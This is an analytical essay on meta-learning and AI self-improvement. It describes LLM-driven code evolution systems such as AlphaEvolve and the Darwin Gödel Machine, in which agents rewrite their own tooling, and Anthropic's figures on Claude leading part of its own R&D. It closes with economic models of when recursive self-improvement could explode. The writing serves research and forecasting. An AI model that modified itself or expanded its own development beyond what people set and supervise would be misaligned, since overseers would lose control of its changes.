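The methods that used less compute came close to NASNet's accuracy, but so did random search. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar combined random search with shared weights and got results competitive with the leading methods on CIFAR-10 and slightly better than DARTS on a language task. People had already restricted the search to good building blocks, so even a random design was usually decent. Much of the early compute had therefore gone into a search that contributed little, and human design mattered more than the first results suggested. The near tie between Celo2 and Muon may have a similar explanation.

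### Choosing the outer loop

Architecture search lacked a strong simple baseline for two years, and meta-learning for reinforcement learning had a similar gap. In 2025, Goldie and colleagues compared methods on their performance in familiar and new environments, as well as on how much experience and training time each one needs.

The methods need different amounts of compute because they use the inner loop differently. Evolution reruns it for every random change to the rule. Training a second network to imitate a finished rule needs only examples of the rule's inputs and outputs, so it adds little compute. A language model can propose a complete formula, which saves evaluations but relies on compute-intensive pretraining that someone else has already done. The compute used in the final search may therefore be only a small part of the total.

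### Who paid for the trials

Cheap hardware may still deserve some credit for these ideas, because they came out of many experiments that only cheap computing made affordable. The compute used for Celo2 supports this. Training the 30-million-weight language model once takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Moudgil and colleagues tuned the step size for each version of the optimizer. With seven step sizes, testing one version takes over 2,000 times as much compute as meta-training it.

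They report results for about 15 versions on this model. Testing them all takes roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, which an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do in about eight hours for $22 at October 2026 prices. The 1990s workstation would have needed about 3,600 years.

The objection is weaker for ideas that came from analysis. Kemaev and colleagues needed an identity from calculus and knowledge of how the software works, and they used experiments mainly to measure the savings. μP also rests on a derivation. Large networks gave researchers a reason to look for both ideas, but finding them did not require thousands of trials.

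Cheap computing also can't explain why the compute needed fell so quickly after 2022, because the VeLO team already had more computing power than any later group. But it did let a university laboratory test 15 versions. A group in the 1990s could have used smaller test networks, but those can be misleading. Celo, for example, did well on 17 small tasks but became unstable on larger ones.

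## Working systems: language models that rewrite learning code or their own code

Researchers wrote each new version of the Celo2 optimizer themselves, and the outer loop only adjusted the numbers inside it. Since 2025, several groups have instead used a language model to propose new versions as program code. A few of these systems also rewrite part of their own code, as Schmidhuber planned in 1987.

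### The shared loop

The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. A person gives it a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows:

1. The system draws programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
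2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The system compiles the new program and runs the evaluator on it.
4. If the program is correct and ranks high enough, it joins the database, and later prompts can build on it.

AlphaEvolve can keep several separate populations of programs, or keep good programs that differ in features such as length, to stop near-copies of one program from filling the database.

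AutoML-Zero had a similar loop but changed its programs at random. A language model makes much better guesses. As in Levin search, a less probable solution takes proportionally more attempts to find. A useful change that takes 100 bits to write down would need about 10³⁰ blind attempts, but only about 50 by a language model with a 2% chance of writing it each time. Twenty-five years of falling computing prices let a blind search on the same budget find changes only 11 to 17 bits longer. The model learned to guess well through pretraining on code and text that people wrote, so its guesses probably lean towards ideas people have already had.

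### What a run costs

The price of a run is roughly

cost = *N* × (*M* + *V*),

where *N* is the number of candidates, *M* the price of the model calls that propose one candidate, and *V* the price of evaluating it. VeLO's meta-training used at least 10,000 tasks for each small adjustment of its rule. A language model can rewrite a whole procedure in one step, and some of the systems described here get by with dozens or hundreds of candidates per run. Each candidate is expensive, however, because the evaluation may consist of many full training runs or of many more model calls.

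The formula leaves out the cost of pretraining, which for a current language model is about $192 million at October 2026 rents, enough to pay for 8,700 runs of the most expensive system below. Users pay a small part of this through the price of each call. Counting only that part is fair when estimating what a run costs a laboratory today, since developers train these models for other purposes anyway. But it is misleading when judging whether anyone could have built such a system earlier, because a group in the 1990s would have had to pay for the language model too.

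The formula also leaves out people's time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, reports that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting their instructions and scoring before the system reliably produced valid solutions. Brooks wanted to count this human effort.

### AlphaEvolve

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, lists four areas of computing that AlphaEvolve has improved: data centre scheduling, matrix multiplication routines, circuit design, and compiler-generated code. Training a language model is mostly matrix multiplication, so better routines for it can make the next model cheaper to train. A routine that shortened a $192 million training run by 1% would save about $1.9 million, and the company could reuse it in later runs.

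Such a saving lowers the bill as cheaper hardware would, but it belongs to *A* in *E* = *S* × *P* × *A*, because the same chips at the same price do more useful work.

Outside groups have built open versions of the loop, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares some of them. With matched settings and budgets, CodeEvolve beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems. This lead is modest, but a larger number of attempts doesn't explain it. CodeEvolve also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. That comparison doesn't control for budget, but it suggests that much of the method works without Google's resources.

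### Evolving rules for reinforcement learning

The system closest to classical meta-learning, described in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026), searches for new update rules. Each rule is executable code that defines the loss and any extra networks the rule needs, whereas LPG learned its rule as the weights of a network. The agent's policy network and optimizer stay the same.

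The language model makes new rules by rewriting one component of an existing rule or by combining two rules. To encourage new ideas, Sygkounas and colleagues forbade the field's standard mechanisms, such as training a value function on its own later predictions.

Each candidate trained agents in five simple environments, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, with five random seeds in each. The program scaled the results to between 0 and 1 and averaged them. A candidate survived if its score was at least the average for its population.

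A search ran for ten generations with at least 24 new candidates in each, so it required at least 240 candidates and 6,000 training runs. Each generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs, so the whole search used about 1,200 GPU-hours. At $1.60 an hour, the median posted price of GPUs from 2020 to 2023, the search would cost about $1,900, or at most $8 per candidate. A 20,000-token proposal, at an assumed $15 per million tokens, would add 30 cents, so most of the money goes to training runs, as in classical meta-training.

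Sygkounas and colleagues ran two searches with each of two language models, using the same number of generations and candidates in every search. The GPT-5.2 searches ended at scores of 0.65 to 0.69, and the Claude 4.5 Opus searches at 0.37 to 0.47. The quality of the models' proposals therefore mattered a great deal, although two searches per model are too few for a precise comparison.

How the program chose rules to combine also mattered. In the main experiments, it gave equal weight to a rule's score and to how much its code differed from its partner's. When it considered only one of the two, the searches with GPT-5.2 reached about 0.50 or 0.56. Using both improved results with the same number of attempts, but the gain was smaller than the gap between the two language models.

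Sygkounas and colleagues then tuned the two best rules and compared them with standard algorithms, including PPO and SAC, on ten environments, five of them new. One evolved rule, which learns a model of its environment and trains the policy to imitate short plans, scored 248 on a simulated swimmer, against 95 for PPO and 88 for SAC. On a walking robot, it scored 1,604, against 3,163 for PPO and 4,595 for SAC. These figures use the best score from each training run. The search also used best scores, so it did not penalize rules that peaked early and then got worse. Both evolved rules often failed to hold their best performance until the end of training.

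Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the winning rules were new combinations of known mechanisms. They attribute this to both the search space and the limits of the language model.

The training runs were not far beyond the machines of the 1990s. The policy network has about 71,000 weights on the largest training task. If a run lasts a million steps and uses each step ten times, it takes about 4 × 10¹² FLOP, or half a day on the 1990s workstation. A hundred workstations could have finished 6,000 such runs in a month, though simulating the environments and running the more complicated rules would have added to the time. But no program that could propose working code was available at any realistic price. Cheap computing made this search practical mainly by making the language model possible.

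### Autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which runs on a single GPU. According to his announcement, reposted by Garry's List, it contains about 630 lines of code for training a small language model. A person writes the instructions, and an AI agent edits the training code and can change the network's architecture, the optimizer and any of the settings.

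Every experiment is a complete training run of exactly five minutes. If a change lowers the validation loss, the agent saves it and continues from there. The fixed time limit makes it easy to compare larger and smaller models on the same GPU. It also makes the results depend on the hardware. A design that does better than another on an H100 may do worse on a slower chip, where five minutes allow less training.

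Twelve experiments fit into an hour and about 100 into a night. On a rented H100 at $2.74 an hour, one experiment costs 23 cents and a night about $23, plus the agent's model calls. At 40% of the chip's peak speed, each five-minute training run uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 1990s workstation would have needed 38 years for one experiment, so here evaluating changes depends on cheap computing as much as proposing them does.

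Bansal (2026), in *Karpathy's Autoresearch*, reports that agents made 110 changes in 12 hours to nanochat, the larger project that autoresearch came from, and lowered its validation loss without slowing training. Over about a month, the time nanochat needed to train a GPT-2-level model on eight H100s fell from three hours to two. At current rental prices, that cuts the cost from $66 to $44, but it isn't clear how much of the saving came from the agents.

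The loop has no safeguard against lucky results, so after 100 comparisons on the same validation data, some of the saved changes may have scored better only by chance. Wu and colleagues' statistical test would guard against this, but it would require many more evaluations.

Fortune (2026) notes that the agent follows a single path, always building on its latest version. Karpathy told his followers that the next step was for many agents to explore different paths in parallel, like a research community. He also thinks the method can improve any measure that is reasonably cheap to evaluate. If he is right, the research problems such agents can work on depend largely on the cost of an evaluation.

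### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark test in place of the proof that the original Gödel machine requires. Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, was one of its senior authors.

The system, DGM, improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets the model run commands and edit files. DGM rewrites this software but doesn't change the model. The first agent had only two tools, a command line and an editor that could show or replace whole files.

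At each step, the program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. A separate language model reads a record of that agent's work on a benchmark task and suggests one general improvement. The agent then writes the improvement into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive with its benchmark score. Changing the agent is a coding task, so an agent that is better at coding should also be better at changing itself.

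The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*s* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *s* is its score between 0 and 1 and *n* is the number of working versions already made from it. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no descendants gets a weight of 0.5. With four descendants, its weight falls to 0.1. An agent that solves only 20% of the tasks and has no descendants gets 0.047, so the program still tries it now and then.

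Zhang and colleagues ran 80 steps with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source software. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best human-built open-source agent using the same model, with results checked by the SWE-bench team, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. A second run, on 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.0% to 38.0%. The gain on the full Polyglot benchmark was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%, probably in part because the search had picked an agent that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

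The changes were sensible but ordinary engineering. New versions could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. They also tried a task several times and used a language model to choose the best answer. Repeated attempts cost money, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the first, so some of the improvement in score came from spending more on each task.

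A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Evaluating one agent on 60 tasks cost $350. About half of the 80 new agents could still edit code and took this test, at a total cost of roughly $14,000, almost two-thirds of the cost of the run. Testing all 80 on 200 tasks would have cost over $90,000, which the program avoided by giving most agents only 10 or 60 tasks. On Polyglot, with a cheaper model and easier tasks, 60 tasks cost $5. The price of a given level of model performance has kept falling, so the same run would probably cost much less today.

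### Ablations of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of DGM with parts removed. In one, the first agent wrote every change, so the agents improved but the one writing the changes did not. Another had no archive and always continued from the latest working agent. The greedy version kept the archive but always chose the agent with the highest score.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
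|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always continues from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive gained almost nothing, so more attempts were not enough by themselves. In that version, a bad change could damage the agent, and every later change had to start from the damaged agent. With the archive but without self-modification, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points. Self-modification added another 11, a little over a third of the full gain.

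The 11-point lead is less certain than the table suggests. A score near 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points from chance alone. In the same comparison on Polyglot, the full system leads by five tasks out of 50. That lead is unlikely to be the result of a single lucky run, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points.

The comparison also gives each version the same number of attempts, not the same budget. The full system cost about $22,000, while the version without self-modification and the version without an archive cost about $10,000 each. With the full system's budget, the version without self-modification, in which the first agent wrote every change, could have made about twice as many attempts. Its progress had slowed early in the run, so the extra attempts might not have helped much, but the published scores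 are not enough to tell.

In the full system, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent wrote every change. This is better evidence than the benchmark score that the system became better at changing itself. However, the version without an archive also modified itself, and its figure was also only 32.5%. Self-modification seems to have helped only because the archive let the system go back when a change did harm.

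The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent found on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The agent found on Polyglot, which had used OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 36.8% of that benchmark with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs of general improvement, but nearly all the benefit on Polyglot disappeared when the model changed.

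### Improving a product or improving the improver

Most of these systems improve a product rather than themselves. Autoresearch may find a better way to train a small language model, but that model does not write the next change. AlphaEvolve can speed up the training of the next generation of language models, which may then be used in a better AlphaEvolve. That loop includes a company's whole development process and takes months or longer.

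| System | What it rewrites | What stays fixed | Main reported or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Any program with an automatic score | Language model, search procedure | Months of expert time, besides computing |
| Sygkounas and colleagues | Update rule for reinforcement learning | Language model, search procedure, policy network | About $1,900 in GPU time |
| Autoresearch | Training code of a small language model | Agent, five-minute limit | About $23 a night in GPU time |
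| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own tools and way of working | Language model, archive, choice of parents | About $22,000 |

DGM improves part of its own improvement process, because each new agent can write later changes. But it cannot alter the rules for choosing parent agents and maintaining the archive, and it never retrains the language model. Zhang and colleagues left out retraining because of the computing it would need. The omission matters because switching the best SWE-bench agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its score by 9.5 points without further search.

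Later projects allow more of the system to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parent agents by how well all their descendants perform. An agent that scores poorly can therefore get credit for leading to better ones, though the choice still follows a rule that people wrote. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This brings them closer to recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, but does not guarantee that the procedure will keep improving.

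### Anthropic's measurements of its own research

AI companies can also improve the language model itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its model Claude works on later versions of Claude, while people still choose the goals. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude and so has an interest in showing what the model can do.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

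The 52-fold speedup depends on how slow the starting code was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times faster. Anthropic advises readers to look instead at the comparison between models, which shows a large improvement on one well-defined task. Without knowing how many versions of the code each model tried, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better ideas and how much from more attempts.

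An April 2026 experiment gave a group of Claude agents more freedom. They had to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

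Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total, so the people and the agents did not put in equal effort. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, which is much more than editing a training script.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the level at which Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at least at the level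 below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none has reached level 5.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records. It is easier to tell from such records who did a task than whether the task mattered. The index therefore measures how work is divided, and Claude's share could rise without research advancing at the same rate.

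Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research vary widely. In March 2026, 130 research staff answered a survey, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

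METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives a reason to distrust the survey figures, citing METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR, which tests AI models, was reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered earlier models. The review also criticized the report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research well before it automated all of it.

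Claude can lead a large share of the work while the overall speedup stays modest. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else went at its old speed, the whole would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The rest has probably become faster too, but Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck. It also notes that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time but still use computing. The price and supply of computing therefore limit how many of Claude's ideas the company can test.

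## Economic studies: compute, ideas and the pace of self-improvement

Economists and AI researchers have tried to measure how much AI progress depends on computing, how much depends on better algorithms, and how far research labour can substitute for computing when it is scarce. Nearly all their data come from language models and large AI companies, so the results apply to meta-learning only by analogy.

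### Growth in training budgets

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* estimates that training computation doubled every 21.3 months before 2010, based on only 19 systems over nearly six decades, and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022, based on 72 systems of ordinary size. A further 16 very large systems, starting with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, used about 100 times as much computation as the ordinary ones, but the amount then doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months. The researchers chose the systems in this group by judgement. They suggest that large corporations broke the earlier trend because they had larger budgets.

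Dividing the doubling time of computation by the doubling time of price-performance gives the share of the growth, measured in logarithms, that cheaper hardware can explain. For ordinary processors, FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.3 years (27.6 months), so the share before 2010 is 21.3/27.6, or 77%. For the GPUs used in machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years (24.8 months), so the share after 2010 is 5.7/24.8, or 23%. Most of the growth therefore came from cheaper hardware until about 2010 and from higher spending since then.

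The current figures give a similar answer. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The share due to cheaper chips is

ln 1.49 / ln 5 = 0.40 / 1.61 ≈ 25%.

The figure is 21% with the 40.8% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth in computation, fourfold to sixfold, widens the range to between 19% and 29%.

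Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of a frontier training run grows 3.5-fold a year. Part of that increase pays for longer runs, since Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. The fivefold growth therefore breaks down roughly as

5 ≈ 1.43 (cheaper computing) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 2.5 (more spending per hour).

In logarithms, cheaper computing contributes 22%, longer runs 21% and higher hourly spending 57%.

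Two of these factors may soon grow more slowly. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. Higher hourly spending has relied on a few companies taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole. Once they hold a large share of the world's computing power, theirs can grow only about as fast as chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year.

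This calculation covers frontier language models. Nobody seems to have compiled a similar series for meta-learning. Among learned optimizers, Celo2 took less compute to meta-train than the earlier VeLO.

### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

A larger budget explains only part of the improvement in language models, because the methods improved as well. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the two using the published results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights *N* and the amount of training data *D*, and added the year of publication *Y*:

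loss = *c*₁ e^(−*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) / *N*^α + *c*₂ e^(−*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) / *D*^β

The constants α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as the model and its dataset grow. The exponential terms make the loss fall over time even if *N* and *D* stay the same, and Ho and colleagues attribute that fall to better algorithms.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which is faster than hardware improved. But growth in the computation used for training contributed even more to the overall improvement in performance.

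Combining this rate with Epoch AI's figures gives estimates of the factors in *E* = *S* × *P* × *A* for frontier language models. Algorithmic efficiency *A* grows about 2.7-fold a year and the compute budget *S* × *P* fivefold, so effective compute grows about 13-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 38% of that growth, spending (including longer runs) for 47% to 49%, and cheaper hardware for 13% to 15%. The estimates don't cover exactly the same period, since the algorithmic one ends in 2023.

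The estimate of algorithmic progress is also the weakest of the three. Newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, so the data contain few cases in which only size or only design changed. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their formula. Versions in which new architectures change α and β, so that the benefit of a new method depends on scale, predicted the results nearly as well as the version they chose. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an argument by Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies AI research, that correcting for the link between model size and date could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

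### Old programs on new machines

The effects of better hardware and better algorithms are easier to separate in some branches of computing. Ho and colleagues describe a "time leap challenge" for SAT solvers, which are programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. Researchers ran solvers from the early 2000s on a 2019 computer and solvers from 2019 on a 1999 computer. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so better algorithms had contributed about as much as better hardware over those twenty years.

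Between about 2001 and 2020, algorithms for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints, became 9 times faster, while hardware became 20 times faster. Algorithms for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers became 50 times faster. These figures exclude the many problems that could not be solved before and became solvable in that period.

Karpathy made a similar comparison for neural networks in 2022. He reproduced a 1989 network that read handwritten digits, kept it at its original size, and replaced the loss function, the optimizer and the methods for preventing overfitting with modern ones. The error rate fell by 60%. Researchers could already train a network of that size in 1989, so they could have had much of this gain if they had known the modern methods.

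These are close to the two experiments that would best test the claim about meta-learning: running an early method on a modern machine and running a modern method on an early compute budget. SAT solvers suit such a test because an old solver can run on a modern problem without changes. A self-modifying program from 1994 would first need a new task, new instructions and probably a new reward.

### Gains that appear only at scale

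*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes experiments on small Transformers in which researchers removed or replaced one improvement at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the network encodes word order, and measured how much more computation training then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Together, the improvements, including the change from an LSTM to a Transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient, while multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7 times. Some improvements evidently have overlapping effects, so multiplying their separate gains exaggerates the total.

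Adding published estimates for changes they did not test brought the total to less than 100-fold. Yet Ho and colleagues had put the gain since 2012 at about 22,000-fold. To explain the gap, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Reaching a modest loss took an LSTM 7.9 times as much computation, and reaching a lower one took 29 times as much. (The first figure happens to equal the combined gain from the other experiment.)

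They then extrapolated the two curves to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that size, the improvements together would give a 3,360-fold gain, of which the Transformer contributes a factor of 352. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they would give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law predicts over ten years.

The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the researchers estimated its behaviour at budgets many thousands of times larger. Over that range, small errors in the slope of a curve become large errors in the estimate. However, the two scale-dependent changes kept their majority share when the researchers changed the gap between the slopes by 25%. The researchers also tuned the LSTM much less than the field has tuned Transformers over the years, and they did not test better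 training data.

Some meta-learning experiments, such as the meta-training of Celo2, use far less than 10¹⁶ FLOP. If learned learning algorithms scale like language models, researchers running experiments this small would see little benefit from some of the best ideas and might discard them. Cheaper computing would then help researchers recognize good ideas as well as use them.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a different explanation of the same data. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected their budgets to grow and looked for algorithms to match. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for methods that do more with a small run, as academic laboratories do. Celo and its successors came from this kind of search and improved quickly without larger budgets. Historical data can't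 show which explanation is right, because the large developers never worked for long under a fixed budget.

### Why percentage shares depend on the order

If an idea's benefit depends on the compute budget, the share of progress due to ideas has no single value. Using the figures above, suppose a laboratory moves from an old method at 10¹⁶ FLOP to the full set of new methods at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The budget grows 1.3 million-fold, and the new methods multiply effective compute by 3,360 at the larger budget, so effective compute grows about 4.4 billion-fold in total.

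If the laboratory adopts the new methods first, they provide a 20-fold gain, which is 13% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and the larger budget appears to provide the remaining 87%. If it enlarges the budget first, the new methods provide their full 3,360-fold gain, or 37% of the total on the same scale. The starting and end points are the same in both cases.

Shapley values, a technique from game theory, resolve this by averaging over all possible orders. An earlier study of image recognition, which Ho and colleagues took as their model, used them to attribute 25% to 70% of the progress to algorithms and 30% to 55% to computation. Averaging gives a definite number, but that number reflects a convention for sharing credit and is not a prediction of what would have happened if computing had stayed expensive.

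The measured rate of progress also depends on the older method used as the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a mixture-of-experts model, a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. Its advantage over an LSTM increases by about 63% a year as budgets grow. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, so the measured rate of progress against that baseline is zero. Schmidhuber's comparison with the 1990s has a similar problem, because the value of a modern method depends on which old method it replaces and on the assumed size of the training run.

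### Researchers as an input

So far researchers have appeared only through the algorithms they produce. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, include them directly, with a formula that economists often use for factories:

*Y* = *B* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8

Here *Y* is research output in a year, *K* the stock of computing power, *L* the number of researchers, and *B* a constant for everything else. The exponents mean that 1% more computing raises output by 0.2%, while 1% more researchers raise it by 0.8%. Douglas and Verstyuk based these values on shares of income rather than fitting them to their data. In a competitive market, each input's share of income should equal its exponent, and American research and development firms pay out about 80% of the value they add as wages and benefits.

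They compared the formula with about five decades of records. AI papers and patents doubled roughly every ten years, while computing power doubled every two. An exponent of 0.2 turns a two-year doubling into a ten-year doubling, so the formula gives about the right pace even without extra researchers. They concluded that cheaper computing was the main driver of progress. Computing power has a small exponent, but it grew so fast that the number of researchers would have had to rise by about 9% a year to contribute as much.

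However, the data on computing cover the whole American economy, and Douglas and Verstyuk assume that a constant fraction of that computing went to AI, which is almost certainly wrong for recent years. They note that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Results on machine-learning benchmarks also improved much faster than papers and patents did. Their index of these results doubled every 2.5 to 3 years.

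The formula can fit this if the computing used for AI doubled every six months after 2010, because an exponent of 0.2 then gives a doubling every 2.5 years. But most of that growth came from higher spending, so a better fit to the benchmarks would weaken the case that falling prices were the main driver in recent years. The number of papers is also a doubtful measure of progress, because a paper on a minor variation counts as much as the first Transformer paper.

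### When computing stays fixed

Recursive self-improvement raises the opposite possibility, that research labour could grow enormously while computing stays the same. An AI system that could do a researcher's work could run in thousands of copies. Whether research then speeds up in proportion depends on how well labour can replace computing, and the formula above fixes the answer in advance. A more general version leaves it open:

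*F* = [½*K*^*r* + ½*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

*F* is the total research effort, and the equal weights of ½ keep the example simple. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(*KL*), the same type that Douglas and Verstyuk used. When σ is above 1, each input is a good replacement for the other.

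Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1 and labour then grows tenfold. If σ = 0.5, then *r* = −1, and research effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Adding more labour can never raise effort above 2, because the computing term alone contributes 0.5 to the denominator.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
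| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

With equal weights, the formula is symmetric in its two inputs, so it also describes a fixed group of researchers whose computing gets cheaper. If they have 100,000 times as much computing, their research effort rises 316-fold at σ = 1, about 25,000-fold at σ = 2, and slightly less than twofold at σ = 0.5. Schmidhuber's factor of 100,000 could therefore have transformed the field or barely affected it, depending on how well the extra computing could substitute for more people and ideas.

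### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine this formula with a feedback loop. They suppose that an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, and the copies look for still better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency *A* then grows at the rate

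d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ,

where θ is a constant. The exponent φ shows whether earlier progress makes further ideas easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work.

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth explodes only if φ is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion too. If σ is above 1, growth explodes if φ + λ exceeds 1, and earlier research leaves open whether it does. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, for example, self-improvement would accelerate without limit at σ = 2 but slow down at σ = 0.5.

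The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, is based on how companies responded to prices. As researchers became more expensive relative to computing, companies bought more computing per researcher. If a 1% rise in the relative price of researchers goes with a rise of more than 1% in computing per researcher, σ is above 1. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so computing and labour appeared to be good substitutes.

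They then tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. If a company's research computing and largest training run both grow fivefold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Cheaper chips don't necessarily make the experiments cheaper, since each experiment is larger than the last. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

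The estimates support opposite forecasts, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training every year. This assumption implies that the number of large experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if the ratio varied.

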